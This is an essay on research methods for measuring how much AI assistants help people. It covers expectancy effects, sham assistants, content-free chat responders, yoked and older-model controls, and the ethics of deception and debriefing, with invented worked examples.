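People who use a real assistant for months can still be wrong about whether it helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

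| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and months of using it hardly changed their minds. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

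The study had no sham assistant, so it couldn't isolate an expectancy effect. The 19% slowdown includes everything that came with permission to use AI, including the developers' beliefs about it. Becker and colleagues think those beliefs may have contributed, because developers who thought the AI was saving them time had no reason to stop using it, even if it was slowing them down. Several developers also said that being in the experiment led them to overuse AI. If optimism did slow them down, expectancy hurt their performance, which is the opposite of the effect people usually worry about.

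The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025. In an update, METR (2026) gave the confidence interval for that slowdown as 2% to 39%. It also reported new data from ten of the same developers, who took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. METR suspects that the true gain was larger, because many developers now avoid studies or tasks that might require them to work without AI. It is redesigning the experiment.

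Users can also underestimate how much AI helps. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server with or without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that the Copilot users finished 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%. The same review describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to write clinical notes. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but this belief was not associated overall with actual time savings.

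Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

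### Disappointment, rivalry and guesswork

Beliefs can change scores in the control group too. If disappointment lowers the search group's average from 60 to 57, and AI users score 66, uplift appears to be 9 points instead of 6. METR saw a similar effect in its later study, where some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.

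Control participants may also try harder than usual. Psychologists call this compensatory rivalry, or the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who beat a steam drill. For example, a programmer who worries that AI will replace her may want to prove that she can do without it. If the search group scores 64 for this reason, uplift shrinks to 2. The effect is likely to be strongest among professionals whose employer is deciding whether to buy the tool, and probably weaker among students working on an unfamiliar laboratory task.

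Participants in either group may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, and the wording of a question can encourage this. Kosch and colleagues asked people whether they would do better than the other groups. A search user who reads that question may realise that somebody else got an AI, so the question could cause the disappointment that the researchers wanted to measure.

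Disappointment and rivalry can occur in the same group and partly cancel out, so the group's average can look ordinary even when both are present. Researchers are more likely to notice either one if they record when people stopped working and have them rate how motivated they felt.

### Measuring what participants believe

A chatbot user knows that she has a chatbot, so researchers usually can't hide the assignment and have to measure beliefs instead. The two beliefs worth measuring are credibility, which is how sensible an activity seems, and expectancy, which is how much improvement a person expects from it. A student may find a debugging worksheet sensible and still doubt that it will help her find a particular bug.

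The best time to ask students how well they expect to do is after they hear the condition explained and before they start the task. Before the explanation they don't know what they will be doing, and once they have started, their answers partly reflect how well it is going. A useful question uses the same units as the outcome, such as "How many of these ten bugs do you expect to fix?" Both groups should get identical wording that doesn't mention the other condition. Researchers can also ask for a seven-point rating of how much the available tools will help, but it is harder to compare with the eventual score.

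Researchers should then repeat the questions, perhaps after ten minutes and again at the end, because two conditions can start out equally credible but differ greatly in credibility after a few replies. They need the control group's ratings to interpret any change. In the first word-puzzle experiment, average ratings fell from 4.1 before the puzzles to 2.9 afterwards, with similar drops in all three groups. Someone who looked only at the sham-AI groups might have concluded that participants had seen through the deception.

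If the trial includes a sham, researchers should also ask participants which condition they think they had, how sure they are, and why. They should report the guesses separately for each group. If everyone believes they had the real assistant, only the AI group guesses correctly. If the groups are the same size, 50% of all guesses are then correct, the same rate expected from random guessing.

Before revealing the deception, researchers have to ask participants whether they believed in the AI, because people who have just learned about a trick may like to think they suspected it. Kloft and colleagues asked afterwards, and only 27 of 64 people said they had fully believed in the AI. Villa and colleagues also asked afterwards, and 14 of 27 said so. Von Felten and colleagues asked beforehand, and none of their 28 participants suspected anything, though their story may also have been more convincing.

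### Varying the belief and the help separately

The balanced placebo design tries to separate belief from content by varying both. Alcohol researchers have used it to distinguish the effects of drinking from the effects of thinking one has drunk. They gave people tonic water with or without vodka, and told half of each group that it contained vodka and the other half that it didn't. An AI trial on the same plan would have four groups, with these invented scores:

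| | Gets AI content | Gets no AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Hears that AI is helping | 66 | 62 |
| Hears that there is no AI | 65 | 60 |

Believing that AI is helping adds 1 point for people who get the content and 2 points for those who don't. The content adds 4 points for people who believe AI is helping and 5 points for those who don't. An ordinary trial compares only people who have both the content and the belief, who score 66, with people who have neither, who score 60.

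The design is hard to use with a chatbot. People who are told they have an AI but get no useful content will probably notice. For people who get AI content but are told there is no AI, the researchers have to disguise the source. They could say that a human expert is writing the answers, but participants would have expectations about an expert too, and a chatbot replies faster than a person could write.

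Even with a perfect disguise, what users believe about the tool can change the help they get. In the alcohol experiments, the researchers chose the dose of vodka, but in a chat, the response depends on what the user types. A student who thinks she is using a simple search tool may type "loop never ends", while one who thinks she is using a capable AI may paste in her code and describe the symptom. The model will give the second student a better answer. The two groups that get AI content would then differ in the content they received as well as in what they believed.

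The balanced design is better suited to AI that works in the background. Researchers could use a search engine in which an AI reorders the results for half of the participants, and tell half of each group that it does so. Everyone would see a list of links, with no replies that could reveal the deception. The experiments with word puzzles, letters and mice worked for a similar reason, although they only compared different beliefs among people who got no real help. Researchers still can't use a background tool to measure how much people gain from believing in a conversational assistant.

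### What psychedelic trials reveal about blinding

Trials of psychedelic drugs have the same problem. LSD and psilocybin change conscious experience so strongly that participants can often tell whether they took the drug, even if the placebo looks identical. In *How to set up a psychedelic study*, Glennon, Bird and colleagues (2025) discuss this unblinding and "placebo disappointment". Participants who feel the drug working may become more hopeful, while those who feel nothing realise they have missed out. Both reactions would make the drug look more effective than it is.

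A good answer from a chatbot can have the same effect. When our student's assistant finds a mistake she had missed, she learns that it is real and starts to expect more from it. As models improve, the difference between real and sham assistance becomes more obvious, so blinding gets harder. Participants may therefore guess their group correctly at the end of a trial because the model was useful, so correct guesses don't prove that belief caused the higher scores.

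Glennon and colleagues recommend considering open-label extensions, in which participants openly receive the drug after the main trial, and active comparators, which are drugs with effects of their own. In an AI trial, promising everyone access to the model after a single session could reduce disappointment without leading people to postpone their work, because they have to finish the task before they get access. An older model can serve as the active comparator if the aim is to measure what the new model adds.

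### Why adjusting for expectancy can make things worse

Suppose the ratings show that AI users expected to do better than search users. Correcting for this by comparing people with the same expectations, or by adding the ratings to a regression, can introduce a new bias, because being assigned to AI or search influenced the ratings.

In this invented trial, half of the people in each group are skilled programmers. AI raises everyone's score by 6 points, and expectations have no effect.

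| | Search group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled programmers | 70, high expectations | 76, high expectations |
| Less skilled programmers | 50, low expectations | 56, high expectations |
| Average score | 60 | 66 |

The unadjusted comparison gives the correct answer of 6 points. If we compare only people with high expectations, AI appears to lower scores by 4 points. Everyone in the AI group has high expectations, but only the skilled programmers in the search group do, so this adjustment compares all the AI users, who average 66, with the best search users, who average 70.

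Real data would rarely be this extreme, but the same bias arises whenever a trait such as skill affects both expectations and scores. Excluding participants who saw through a sham creates a similar problem, since it may remove the most perceptive people from only one group.

It is safe to adjust for beliefs recorded before assignment. Becker and colleagues did this with developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take. Tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and took 34% longer on average than tasks without it. Using the forecasts to account for difficulty reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. Researchers can similarly ask all participants, before assignment, how well they would expect to do with AI and with search. Those answers can make the uplift estimate more precise, but they can't show how much of the uplift came from belief.

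To estimate that, researchers have to vary belief at random. They could give half of the search group a plain description of its training and the other half an enthusiastic but truthful one. If the enthusiastic version raised expectations by as much as getting the AI did, and raised scores by 1 point, belief would account for about 1 of the 6 points of uplift. This assumes that the description affects scores only through expectations, and that expectations help search users and AI users equally. With a standard deviation of 15 points and 200 people hearing each version, the margin of error would be about 3 points. Researchers could then rule out belief as the explanation for all 6 points, but they couldn't distinguish a small effect from none.

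Raising the search group's expectations will probably work better than describing the AI negatively. In the letter experiment, people who had read that the AI made users perform worse still expected it to help them.

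## The control conditions available and what each isolates

Whatever a control condition shares with the AI condition drops out of the difference in scores. A search engine has little in common with a chatbot, so a comparison with search includes almost everything that might have helped. An older chatbot has nearly everything in common with a new one, so little remains except the new model's better answers. These are the main options for the debugging trial:

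| Control | What participants get | Same as in the AI group | Missing | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | A browser without AI | Task, time, public information | The model and the conversation | AI answers turn up in the search results |
| Search and a notebook | A text box that asks for explanations | Explaining in writing | Any reply | People write one line, or far more than AI users do |
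| Content-free responder | A chat partner with stock replies | Chat format and explaining | Task information | The replies give hints, or users give up on it |
| Sham assistant | A weak assistant that researchers present as capable | Initial expectations, chat format | Most of the useful content | Users see through it or follow its bad advice |
| Older or open model | A real assistant | Nearly everything | Whatever is new in the new model | Users recognise the model |
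| Yoked or static answers | Model output written earlier | Content of the same kind | Writing prompts and asking follow-up questions | The answers don't fit the reader's problem |
| Model working alone | No participants | The model and the task | The user | The result depends on who writes the prompt |

### Search only

It has become difficult to let a control group search the web without exposing it to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that websites publish AI-written text. Some trials therefore restrict the control group to older material, such as the "2023 level online resources" in a control Anthropic has described.

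That restriction keeps AI out, but it also removes every forum post and manual written since 2023. If our student's bug involves a newer programming library, the control group has nothing to read about it, and the model gets credit for facts that the current web would have supplied. For debugging, it is probably better to use the current web, switch off AI answers and block known chatbots. A few AI-written pages will get through, but people outside the trial would find them too.

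### A notebook that asks for explanations

The simplest way to get the control group to explain the problem is to ask them to. After five minutes, and every ten minutes after that, a text box next to the search window could display the questions: "What should the program do? What does it do instead? What do you think is causing the difference?" Participants would type their answers but get no reply. If this group does better than a search-only group, the writing helped, and if the AI group does better still, something other than written explanation caused the additional improvement.

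The notebook's wording determines which effect it reproduces. In LearnLab's *Does learning from examples improved tutored problem solving?*, students read a physics example line by line. Half had to explain each line to themselves, while the others had to paraphrase it, because earlier research had found that paraphrasing suppresses self-explanation. Two notebooks could use the same contrast. One would prompt only for a description of the symptoms, which allows an articulation effect, and the other would also prompt for causes, which encourages self-explanation.

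A notebook should also let people revise what they type, because chatbot users edit their prompts before sending them. In *Content-Free Computer Supports for Self-Explaining*, Chou and Liang point out that most research on self-explanation has people speak. They tested a typing interface that lets students revise what they have written.

Researchers can easily require too much or too little writing in the notebook condition. If AI users type about 150 words in half an hour and notebook users must write 400, the notebook users have less time to debug and write more explanation than the AI users did. A small pilot of the AI condition shows how much its users write and when, so researchers can then require about as much in the notebook.

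### A content-free responder

A notebook doesn't answer, and some people may stop writing to it for that reason. A content-free responder keeps them going with replies that contain no help. Its instructions to participants can be honest:

> You have a chat partner while you work. It can't see your code and doesn't know the answer. It will ask you to say more about what you are doing. Please answer in full sentences. You can return to the editor or the search engine at any time.

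The program itself can follow four rules:

1. Reply to every message after about as long as the real model takes.
2. Send the next reply on a fixed list, whatever the message says.
3. If the message contains a question mark, send "I can't answer that. What do you think?" instead.
4. Never confirm, correct or praise anything, and never introduce a technical word.

Suppose our student writes that her search sometimes never finishes. The responder replies, "What have you noticed so far?" She writes that it finishes when the item is in the queue and hangs when it isn't, and the responder asks, "What do you think might explain that?" She then says that the position goes down on every pass and asks whether that is wrong. The question mark triggers the reply "I can't answer that. What do you think?" All three replies would also suit someone working out why a cake didn't rise, which is a good test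 of whether they are free of content.

Chi and colleagues (2001) tried something similar with human tutors. Eleven tutors each taught an eighth-grader about blood circulation in their usual way. A week later, each taught a different student while avoiding explanations and feedback and using prompts such as "Anything else to say about it?" Both kinds of session lasted about 1.8 hours. On average, the tutors made 178 statements, down from 621, and the students made 375, up from 206.

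The students learned about as much from the prompts as from ordinary tutoring. But with 11 students in each condition, the study could have detected only a very large difference, so the methods may not be equally good. The students were also reading a text that contained the answers. Search users are in a similar position when a good web page exists, so a content-free responder could be a strong control in that case.

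### How a neutral question gives the answer away

"What happens on the next pass through the loop?" gives our student most of the help she needs, because her bug is a loop that never ends and the question directs her attention to the loop and to following it one step at a time. The same question would be nearly neutral in a program with twenty possible faults. Chi and colleagues counted a tutor's remark as a hint even when it was no more specific than "So, it's kind of leaving out the lungs there?"

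The timing of a control's replies can reveal as much about the answer as their wording. A human operator who knows the answer might send "Are you sure?" only after wrong ideas, and the student would soon learn that silence means she is right. A language model instructed not to help could do the same if it can see the code. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a trial of a chatbot that questions students about their essays, the control chatbot was also instructed not to write text for them, but it read the essay and the conversation before every reply. That makes it a good comparison for general tutoring, but it isn't content-free.

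Researchers can check whether the responder's replies leak information about the bug by showing them to people who can't see the code or the student's messages. With nine possible bugs, the replies leak information if these readers pick the right one more than about 11% of the time. A fixed list in a fixed order passes this test because it is the same for every bug, but it can still contain good general advice. "Have you tried the smallest possible example?" doesn't reveal which bug is present, but a student who follows it may search a one-item queue for something else and trigger the bug. Someone who hasn't seen the tasks should therefore write the list, and it should prompt students to say more without suggesting what to try.

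A responder can also fail by being obviously useless. After three stock replies, our student may decide the chat is a waste of time, stop explaining and become annoyed. Suppose a good matched session would score 63 and the new model scores 66, so the model contributes 3 points. If annoyance lowers the control score to 60, the model appears to contribute 6. If a leaky responder raises the control score to 65, the model appears to contribute only 1. The honest instructions above should reduce annoyance, because nobody expects answers, but they also mean the control group starts with lower expectations than the AI group.

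### Two conversation programs without answers

The longest-running precedent comes from mental health. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, imitates a therapist by turning what people type into questions. If someone writes that her mother takes care of her, ELIZA asks who else in her family does. Manage Your Life Online (MYLO) also asks questions and gives no advice, but it looks for key terms and chooses questions meant to help people see their problem differently. Comparing the two therefore tests whether better-chosen questions help.

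*Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (Gaffney and colleagues, 2014) reports the pilot, which had 48 students. Distress fell in both groups. MYLO users found their program more helpful and said it had done more to resolve their problems, especially if they had expected a computer to help. *Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison online, mostly with students. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* (Bennion, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) did the same with people over 50.

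| | Bird and colleagues | Bennion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 171 | 94 (of 112) |
| Average session: MYLO, ELIZA | 13 minutes, 5 minutes | 24 minutes, 15 minutes |
| Distress with MYLO, before and after (0–10) | 6.4, 5.1 | 6.2, 3.7 |
| Distress with ELIZA, before and after (0–10) | 6.3, 5.5 | 6.0, 4.5 |

In both trials, distress fell about two-thirds as much with ELIZA as with MYLO, and the difference immediately after the session was not statistically significant. Two weeks later, Bennion and colleagues found a one-point difference in MYLO's favour, which was just about significant.

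Neither trial had a group without a chatbot, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of MYLO's benefit was nonspecific. People who volunteer because something is upsetting them often feel better soon afterwards anyway. The older participants rated ELIZA's helpfulness at 1.4 out of 10 and MYLO's at 2.9, so it is hard to believe that either conversation produced most of the improvement. Researchers who also want to know whether the session did anything need an inactive control as well as an active one.

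Structural equivalence is also hard to achieve with a dull chatbot. Bennion and colleagues gave ELIZA the same layout and input method as MYLO, yet its users left nine minutes earlier. Forcing them to stay would equalise the time but might annoy them more. Researchers could instead fix the total task time and let people divide it between chatting and working, as they would with a real assistant.

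### Therapy chatbots and the strength of the control

As in trials of human therapists, chatbots look better against weaker controls. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials with university students. Compared with waiting lists and other undemanding controls, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations in three comparisons and anxiety by 0.44 in four. In the two student trials that compared MYLO with ELIZA, the difference in depression was 0.17 in ELIZA's favour, but the confidence interval, from 0.58 in MYLO's favour to 0.91 in ELIZA's, is too wide to show much.

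Even the direction of that last figure is misleading. Shao and colleagues pooled post-session scores, and in the larger trial the MYLO group was more depressed from the start. Its average fell from 11.8 to 10.0, while the ELIZA group's fell from 9.6 to 8.6, so MYLO users improved slightly more but still ended with worse scores. With only two small trials, chance differences between the groups at the start can easily outweigh the program's effect.

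Trials of Woebot, an app that teaches CBT techniques through chat, show a similar pattern. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that in the first trial, students who used Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who only got information, with an effect size of about 0.44, but anxiety didn't differ. Eltahawy and colleagues later compared Woebot with a journaling app, educational material and ELIZA. They detected no differences among the four, according to Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry. The journaling app is close to a notebook control, so this trial directly compared several of the options in the table.

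A good listener may be an effective treatment when the outcome is how people feel. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, assigned 60 Afghan women to ordinary GPT-4, to GPT-4 with instructions to be a supportive listener, or to a waiting list. The women with the supportive listener improved more than both other groups, so researchers can't assume that a version instructed to listen is weaker than the ordinary one. The study doesn't show that stock prompts relieve depression, because it was a small pilot and the listener was GPT-4 writing its own replies.

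### Off-topic chats and missing ingredients

A control chat can also use a fully capable model but discuss an unrelated topic. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with some of them and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. The arguments reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about errors in the screening and the public dataset. The researchers report that corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and approximate size, and the journal is still checking them (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*).

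The off-topic chat keeps constant the chat window, the model's fluency and the time spent. People don't discuss their belief in it, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of the counterevidence from the effect of having any conversation about the theory. An activity without conversation controls for even less. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to the companion chatbot Replika and the other played word games such as Wordle, which controls for a daily online activity but not for having someone to talk to.

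Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, therefore kept the topic and removed one ingredient at a time. Their two experiments had 2,193 participants, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. In the first experiment:

| What the AI or the participants were told | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with evidence and reasons | 10.9 |
| AI should inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
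| AI should keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants take part in a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| AI should persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard chat and by 1.4 points after a chat about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs, so nearly all of the effect depended on talking about the theory. The first experiment suggests that about two-thirds of the effect depended on evidence and argument.

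Removing one ingredient changed others, however. When the model couldn't use evidence, it told far more stories, used more metaphors, and still said that the theory was false. It was still trying to persuade, only by different means, so the 3.8 points for this version aren't a pure measure of what conversation does without content. The other comparisons could each reliably detect only a difference of 6 or 7 points, so an ingredient worth 3 points could have gone unnoticed.

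The first experiment also includes a small test of whether writing out one's reasons changes belief. Most participants wrote out their evidence before rating their belief. One group first rated its belief before writing, so any effect of the writing would have added to its measured fall in belief. Its belief fell by 10.3 points, about the same as in the standard version. Writing down the case for a conspiracy theory apparently doesn't weaken belief in it much. Debugging may be different, because running a program can show the student that her explanation is wrong.

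### A sham assistant

A sham assistant looks like the real one and has the same introduction, but a much weaker model writes its replies. It controls for more than the content-free responder does, because participants start out believing they have capable help. This would be useful if belief had a large effect, but in the experiments with sham AI, belief changed people's expectations far more than their performance.

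Unlike the background AI in those experiments, a sham chatbot has to answer questions, and any answer could reveal that it is a sham. People notice vague answers, but a specific answer may be wrong, and our student could spend ten minutes applying a false fix. The sham would then score below search, say 55, and the real model would appear to contribute 11 points when its total uplift over search is only 6.

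A sham works best in short tasks where a useless reply looks plausible and does little harm. For long tasks with users who know AI well, an honest responder or an older model is usually a better choice.

### Comparing two real models

With an older or openly available model, participants get real help and researchers don't have to pretend. Suppose users can't tell which model they have. Both groups write prompts, expect an AI to help them, wait for replies and read fluent text. Let C be what a model's content adds to the score and N what the form of the session adds, with the subscript 1 for the new model and b for the older one. If the two parts simply add up, then

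E[Y(1)] − E[Y(b)] = (C₁ − C_b) + (N₁ − N_b)

When people use both models in the same way, N₁ and N_b are about equal, so the second bracket is about zero. In the invented example, people using search score 60, those in the matched session 63, those using the older model 65 and those using the new model 66. The form of the session adds 3 points in both AI groups, the older model's content adds 2 and the new model's content adds 3, so the difference between the models is 1 point.

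The 1-point difference between the two models doesn't measure total uplift, C₁ + N₁ = 6, which can only be measured against a search group. If search users had scored 50, total uplift would be 16, and if they had scored 67, AI would be making people perform slightly worse. The models would still differ by 1 point in both cases. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the nonspecific effects, but it also removes everything else the models have in common, including most of their useful content.

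The cancellation is rarely perfect, because better replies change how people behave. MYLO users stayed at least 50% longer than ELIZA users, and a programmer who gets good answers may also write fuller prompts. The new model's replies cause that extra effort, so it is reasonable to count it as part of what the model adds. Excitement about a famous model name doesn't come from the replies, so researchers should prevent it by giving both models the same window, name and reply speed, and by making sure neither reveals which model it is when a user asks.

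*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows how closely researchers can match two assistants. Participants made decisions after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to one with instructions that made it more sycophantic, or without a chat. The two chatbots differed only in those instructions, and each conversation lasted between two and a half and four minutes. The researchers also randomly varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Because everyone made some decisions without a chat, the researchers can measure both the difference between the assistants and the effect of having one. However, participants could send a ready-made first message, which removes much of the writing that an articulation effect depends on.

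Some biology trials have included groups with older models, and their results are easier to weigh alongside the rest of those trials.

### The same model with different instructions

Researchers can also give everyone the same model and vary how people use it. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) did this with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap, who all had Microsoft Copilot. Working in pairs, the employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Half the pairs used Copilot however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript.

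Each group had 97 pairs. Of the pairs with a free choice, 93 produced a plan, and their plans scored 15.6 out of 22. Of the pairs with the fixed procedure, 71 produced a plan, and theirs scored 10.7. In a second task, which people did alone, one group had learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and the other had received ordinary software training. The first group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the second 17.3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. About two-thirds of all the documents got full marks, so there was little room for higher scores.

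The size of the first result is unreliable. One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and nearly half of the people who described their experience of the fixed procedure said they hadn't managed to meet their partner. An AI graded the plans and tended to prefer longer ones, and adjusting for length reduced the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3. Farach and colleagues argue, plausibly, that afternoon tiredness has too weak an effect to explain a gap this large, but the technical trouble alone could have distorted the result a lot.

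In uplift trials, a compulsory procedure, such as a notebook that interrupts people or a chat they must use every five minutes, could lower scores in the same way. If the control group must follow such a procedure while the AI group works freely, any resulting drop in the control group's scores will look like a benefit of the model.

### Answers written for somebody else

In a yoked control, our student might read another student's conversation about the same bug. She gets the explanation and perhaps the fix, but she can't ask what a word means. The gap between the AI group and the yoked group measures the value of asking your own questions, including getting answers that fit your needs better.

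*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments by Craig and colleagues in which each student in the control group watched a video of one student working with a computer tutor. The tutored students learned more in one pair of experiments, but the two groups learned equally in a later pair.

Seven experiments by VanLehn and colleagues suggest one reason why results vary. They compared dialogues about physics with texts that covered the same content. Dialogue was much better when beginners studied material written for intermediate students, but it had no reliable advantage when the material suited the students' level. Conversation seems to help mainly by letting people sort out what they don't understand. Participants in a yoked control would therefore do quite well with a transcript from someone with a similar background,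 but novices would do badly with an expert's transcript.

A static answer can also be written for the person who receives it. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, people in one group each described their conspiracy theory and got a single message tailored to that description. This had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Comparing a single tailored reply with a conversation isolates the back-and-forth, while comparing it with a yoked reply, which comes from someone else's session, isolates the tailoring. An even more minimal control only states a conclusion. In an experiment reported by the ADL, an American organisation that opposes antisemitism, people in one group were told only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy.

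Timing can bias a yoked comparison. If our student gets the whole transcript in the first minute, she has an advantage over someone who spent ten minutes getting the same advice, so each reply should appear at the same point in the session as it did for the original user. Researchers also have to assign transcripts at random, because choosing the clearest ones would give the control group better help than the AI group had.

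### The model working alone

Researchers can also give the task directly to the model and grade its work the same way. Suppose the model alone scores 80, people using it score 66 and people with search score 60. The users benefited from the model but still scored well below it, perhaps because they ignored good advice or asked about the wrong thing. If the model alone scored 30, the users would deserve much more of the credit for the 66.

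Losses of this kind are common. Farach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, except on tasks that involved creating content. This is a strict comparison, because a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI. In the computer-based biology trial described earlier, the models also often did better alone than the novices who used them.

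Even a model working alone depends on somebody to write the prompt. An engineer's carefully tested prompt contains knowledge that a novice wouldn't have. Researchers could run the model with the plain task description, with novices' first messages and with an expert's prompt. A gap between the last two would show how much the result depends on knowing what to ask. Researchers should repeat each run, since the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. For laboratory work, the comparison covers only the written part of the task unless the model can also operate the equipment.

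### Testing people without the assistant afterwards

After the main task, researchers can take away the assistant and give everyone a new bug. If AI users gained mainly by explaining the code to themselves, they should have learned something they can use on the new bug. If the model did the work, they probably won't do better than the control group, as happened with the consultants who used ChatGPT for data science.

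However, a lasting gain could come from the model's explanations or from people's own explaining, and the other controls help distinguish the two. If people with a content-free responder also do better on the new bug than search users, their own explaining probably taught them something. If only the AI users do better, the model's explanations are the more likely cause.

A lack of lasting gain is just as hard to interpret, because a student may have worked out by herself why one line was wrong without learning anything that applies to the next program.

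The choice of test also matters. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that people's belief in a conspiracy theory was still lower two months after they discussed it with an AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people who had talked to an AI didn't become better at judging new claims by themselves. People can remember a conclusion without learning how to reach the next one, so a debugging test could include both a disguised version of the original bug and a new bug of the same kind.

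Some participants also drop out before a delayed test. Only 67 of the 171 people in Bird and colleagues' trial answered the questions two weeks later. A test in the same session avoids this, although it can't show whether the learning lasts. Researchers should mention the test to all groups beforehand or to none, since anyone who expects it may study the model's answers more carefully.

### Deception and debriefing

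In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, students knew that they were using a chatbot, and what they had been told about it was true, but they didn't know that the researchers were comparing two chatbots. Using a sham assistant requires lying to participants rather than just leaving out a detail, because the researchers say it is capable when they have made sure that it isn't.

A true but vague statement often serves the same purpose. Researchers could tell everyone, "You will get one of several assistants. Some are more capable than others, and we will tell you which one you had at the end." Participants then don't know which group they are in, but they can decide whether to accept that uncertainty. The statement will probably lower expectations a little, since nobody can be sure of having one of the better assistants, but it will do so equally in every group.

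Telling participants the AI's goal may also weaken the effect less than researchers fear. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 when they didn't. The experiment couldn't rule out a 6-point reduction in the effect, but the persuasion clearly didn't depend on secrecy.

If deception is still necessary, participants should at least agree in advance that the researchers will withhold or misstate some details until the end. Even in a debugging trial, the assistant should pass messages about distress to a person, because a content-free responder that answers "What do you think?" to someone who mentions suicide would be dangerous. Sham advice should never affect anything outside the study, such as a participant's real software. In yoked controls, one participant reads replies that may repeat what another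 typed, so the original users have to consent to that, and researchers should remove personal details.

Debriefing must come after the last measurement, including any unassisted test, and after participants have said whether they believed the cover story. The researchers should then say plainly what was false and why they used it, correct any bad advice, and let people withdraw their data. Otherwise, someone who spent an hour with a sham assistant may go home believing that AI can't debug or that she can't. If participants might talk to others who haven't taken part yet, the full explanation can wait until data collection ends, provided that the consent form said so and the delay doesn't leave anyone with harmful advice.

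Debriefings in trials of dangerous capabilities should give a narrower correction. If a weak assistant gave participants a faulty laboratory procedure, the debriefing should tell them that the advice was unreliable and that they shouldn't use it, but it shouldn't give them a working procedure.

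## Combining conditions, with a worked example and sample sizes

Each of these controls isolates something different, so a trial that combines several can divide uplift into parts. But every subtraction of one condition's result from another's rests on an assumption, and detecting the smallest parts takes more participants than most trials can recruit.

### Five conditions in one example

The scores in this example are invented and replace the earlier ones. They are for a debugging trial scored out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 in every condition. For now, we treat them as the true averages, with no chance error.

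| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Search only | 40 |
| Search and written explanations | 44 |
| Content-free responder, introduced as capable AI | 46 |
| Fixed model answers | 57 |
| Live model | 62 |

The researchers tell people using the responder that they have a capable AI, so they start out about as hopeful as people using the live model.

| Subtraction | Result | What it estimates | What it assumes |
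|---|---|---|---|
| Live model − search | 22 | Total uplift | Random assignment worked and the search group didn't use AI |
| Responder − search | 6 | Nonspecific part | The replies neither give hints nor annoy people |
| Live model − responder | 16 | Model contribution | Both groups explain, hope and persist equally |
| Written explanations − search | 4 | Explaining in writing | The questions prompt explanation without teaching debugging |
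| Responder − written explanations | 2 | Belief in AI and getting replies | Both groups explain equally |
| Fixed answers − search | 17 | Reading model output | The answers fit the reader's bug |
| Live model − fixed answers | 5 | Having one's own conversation | The fixed answers are as good as the live ones |

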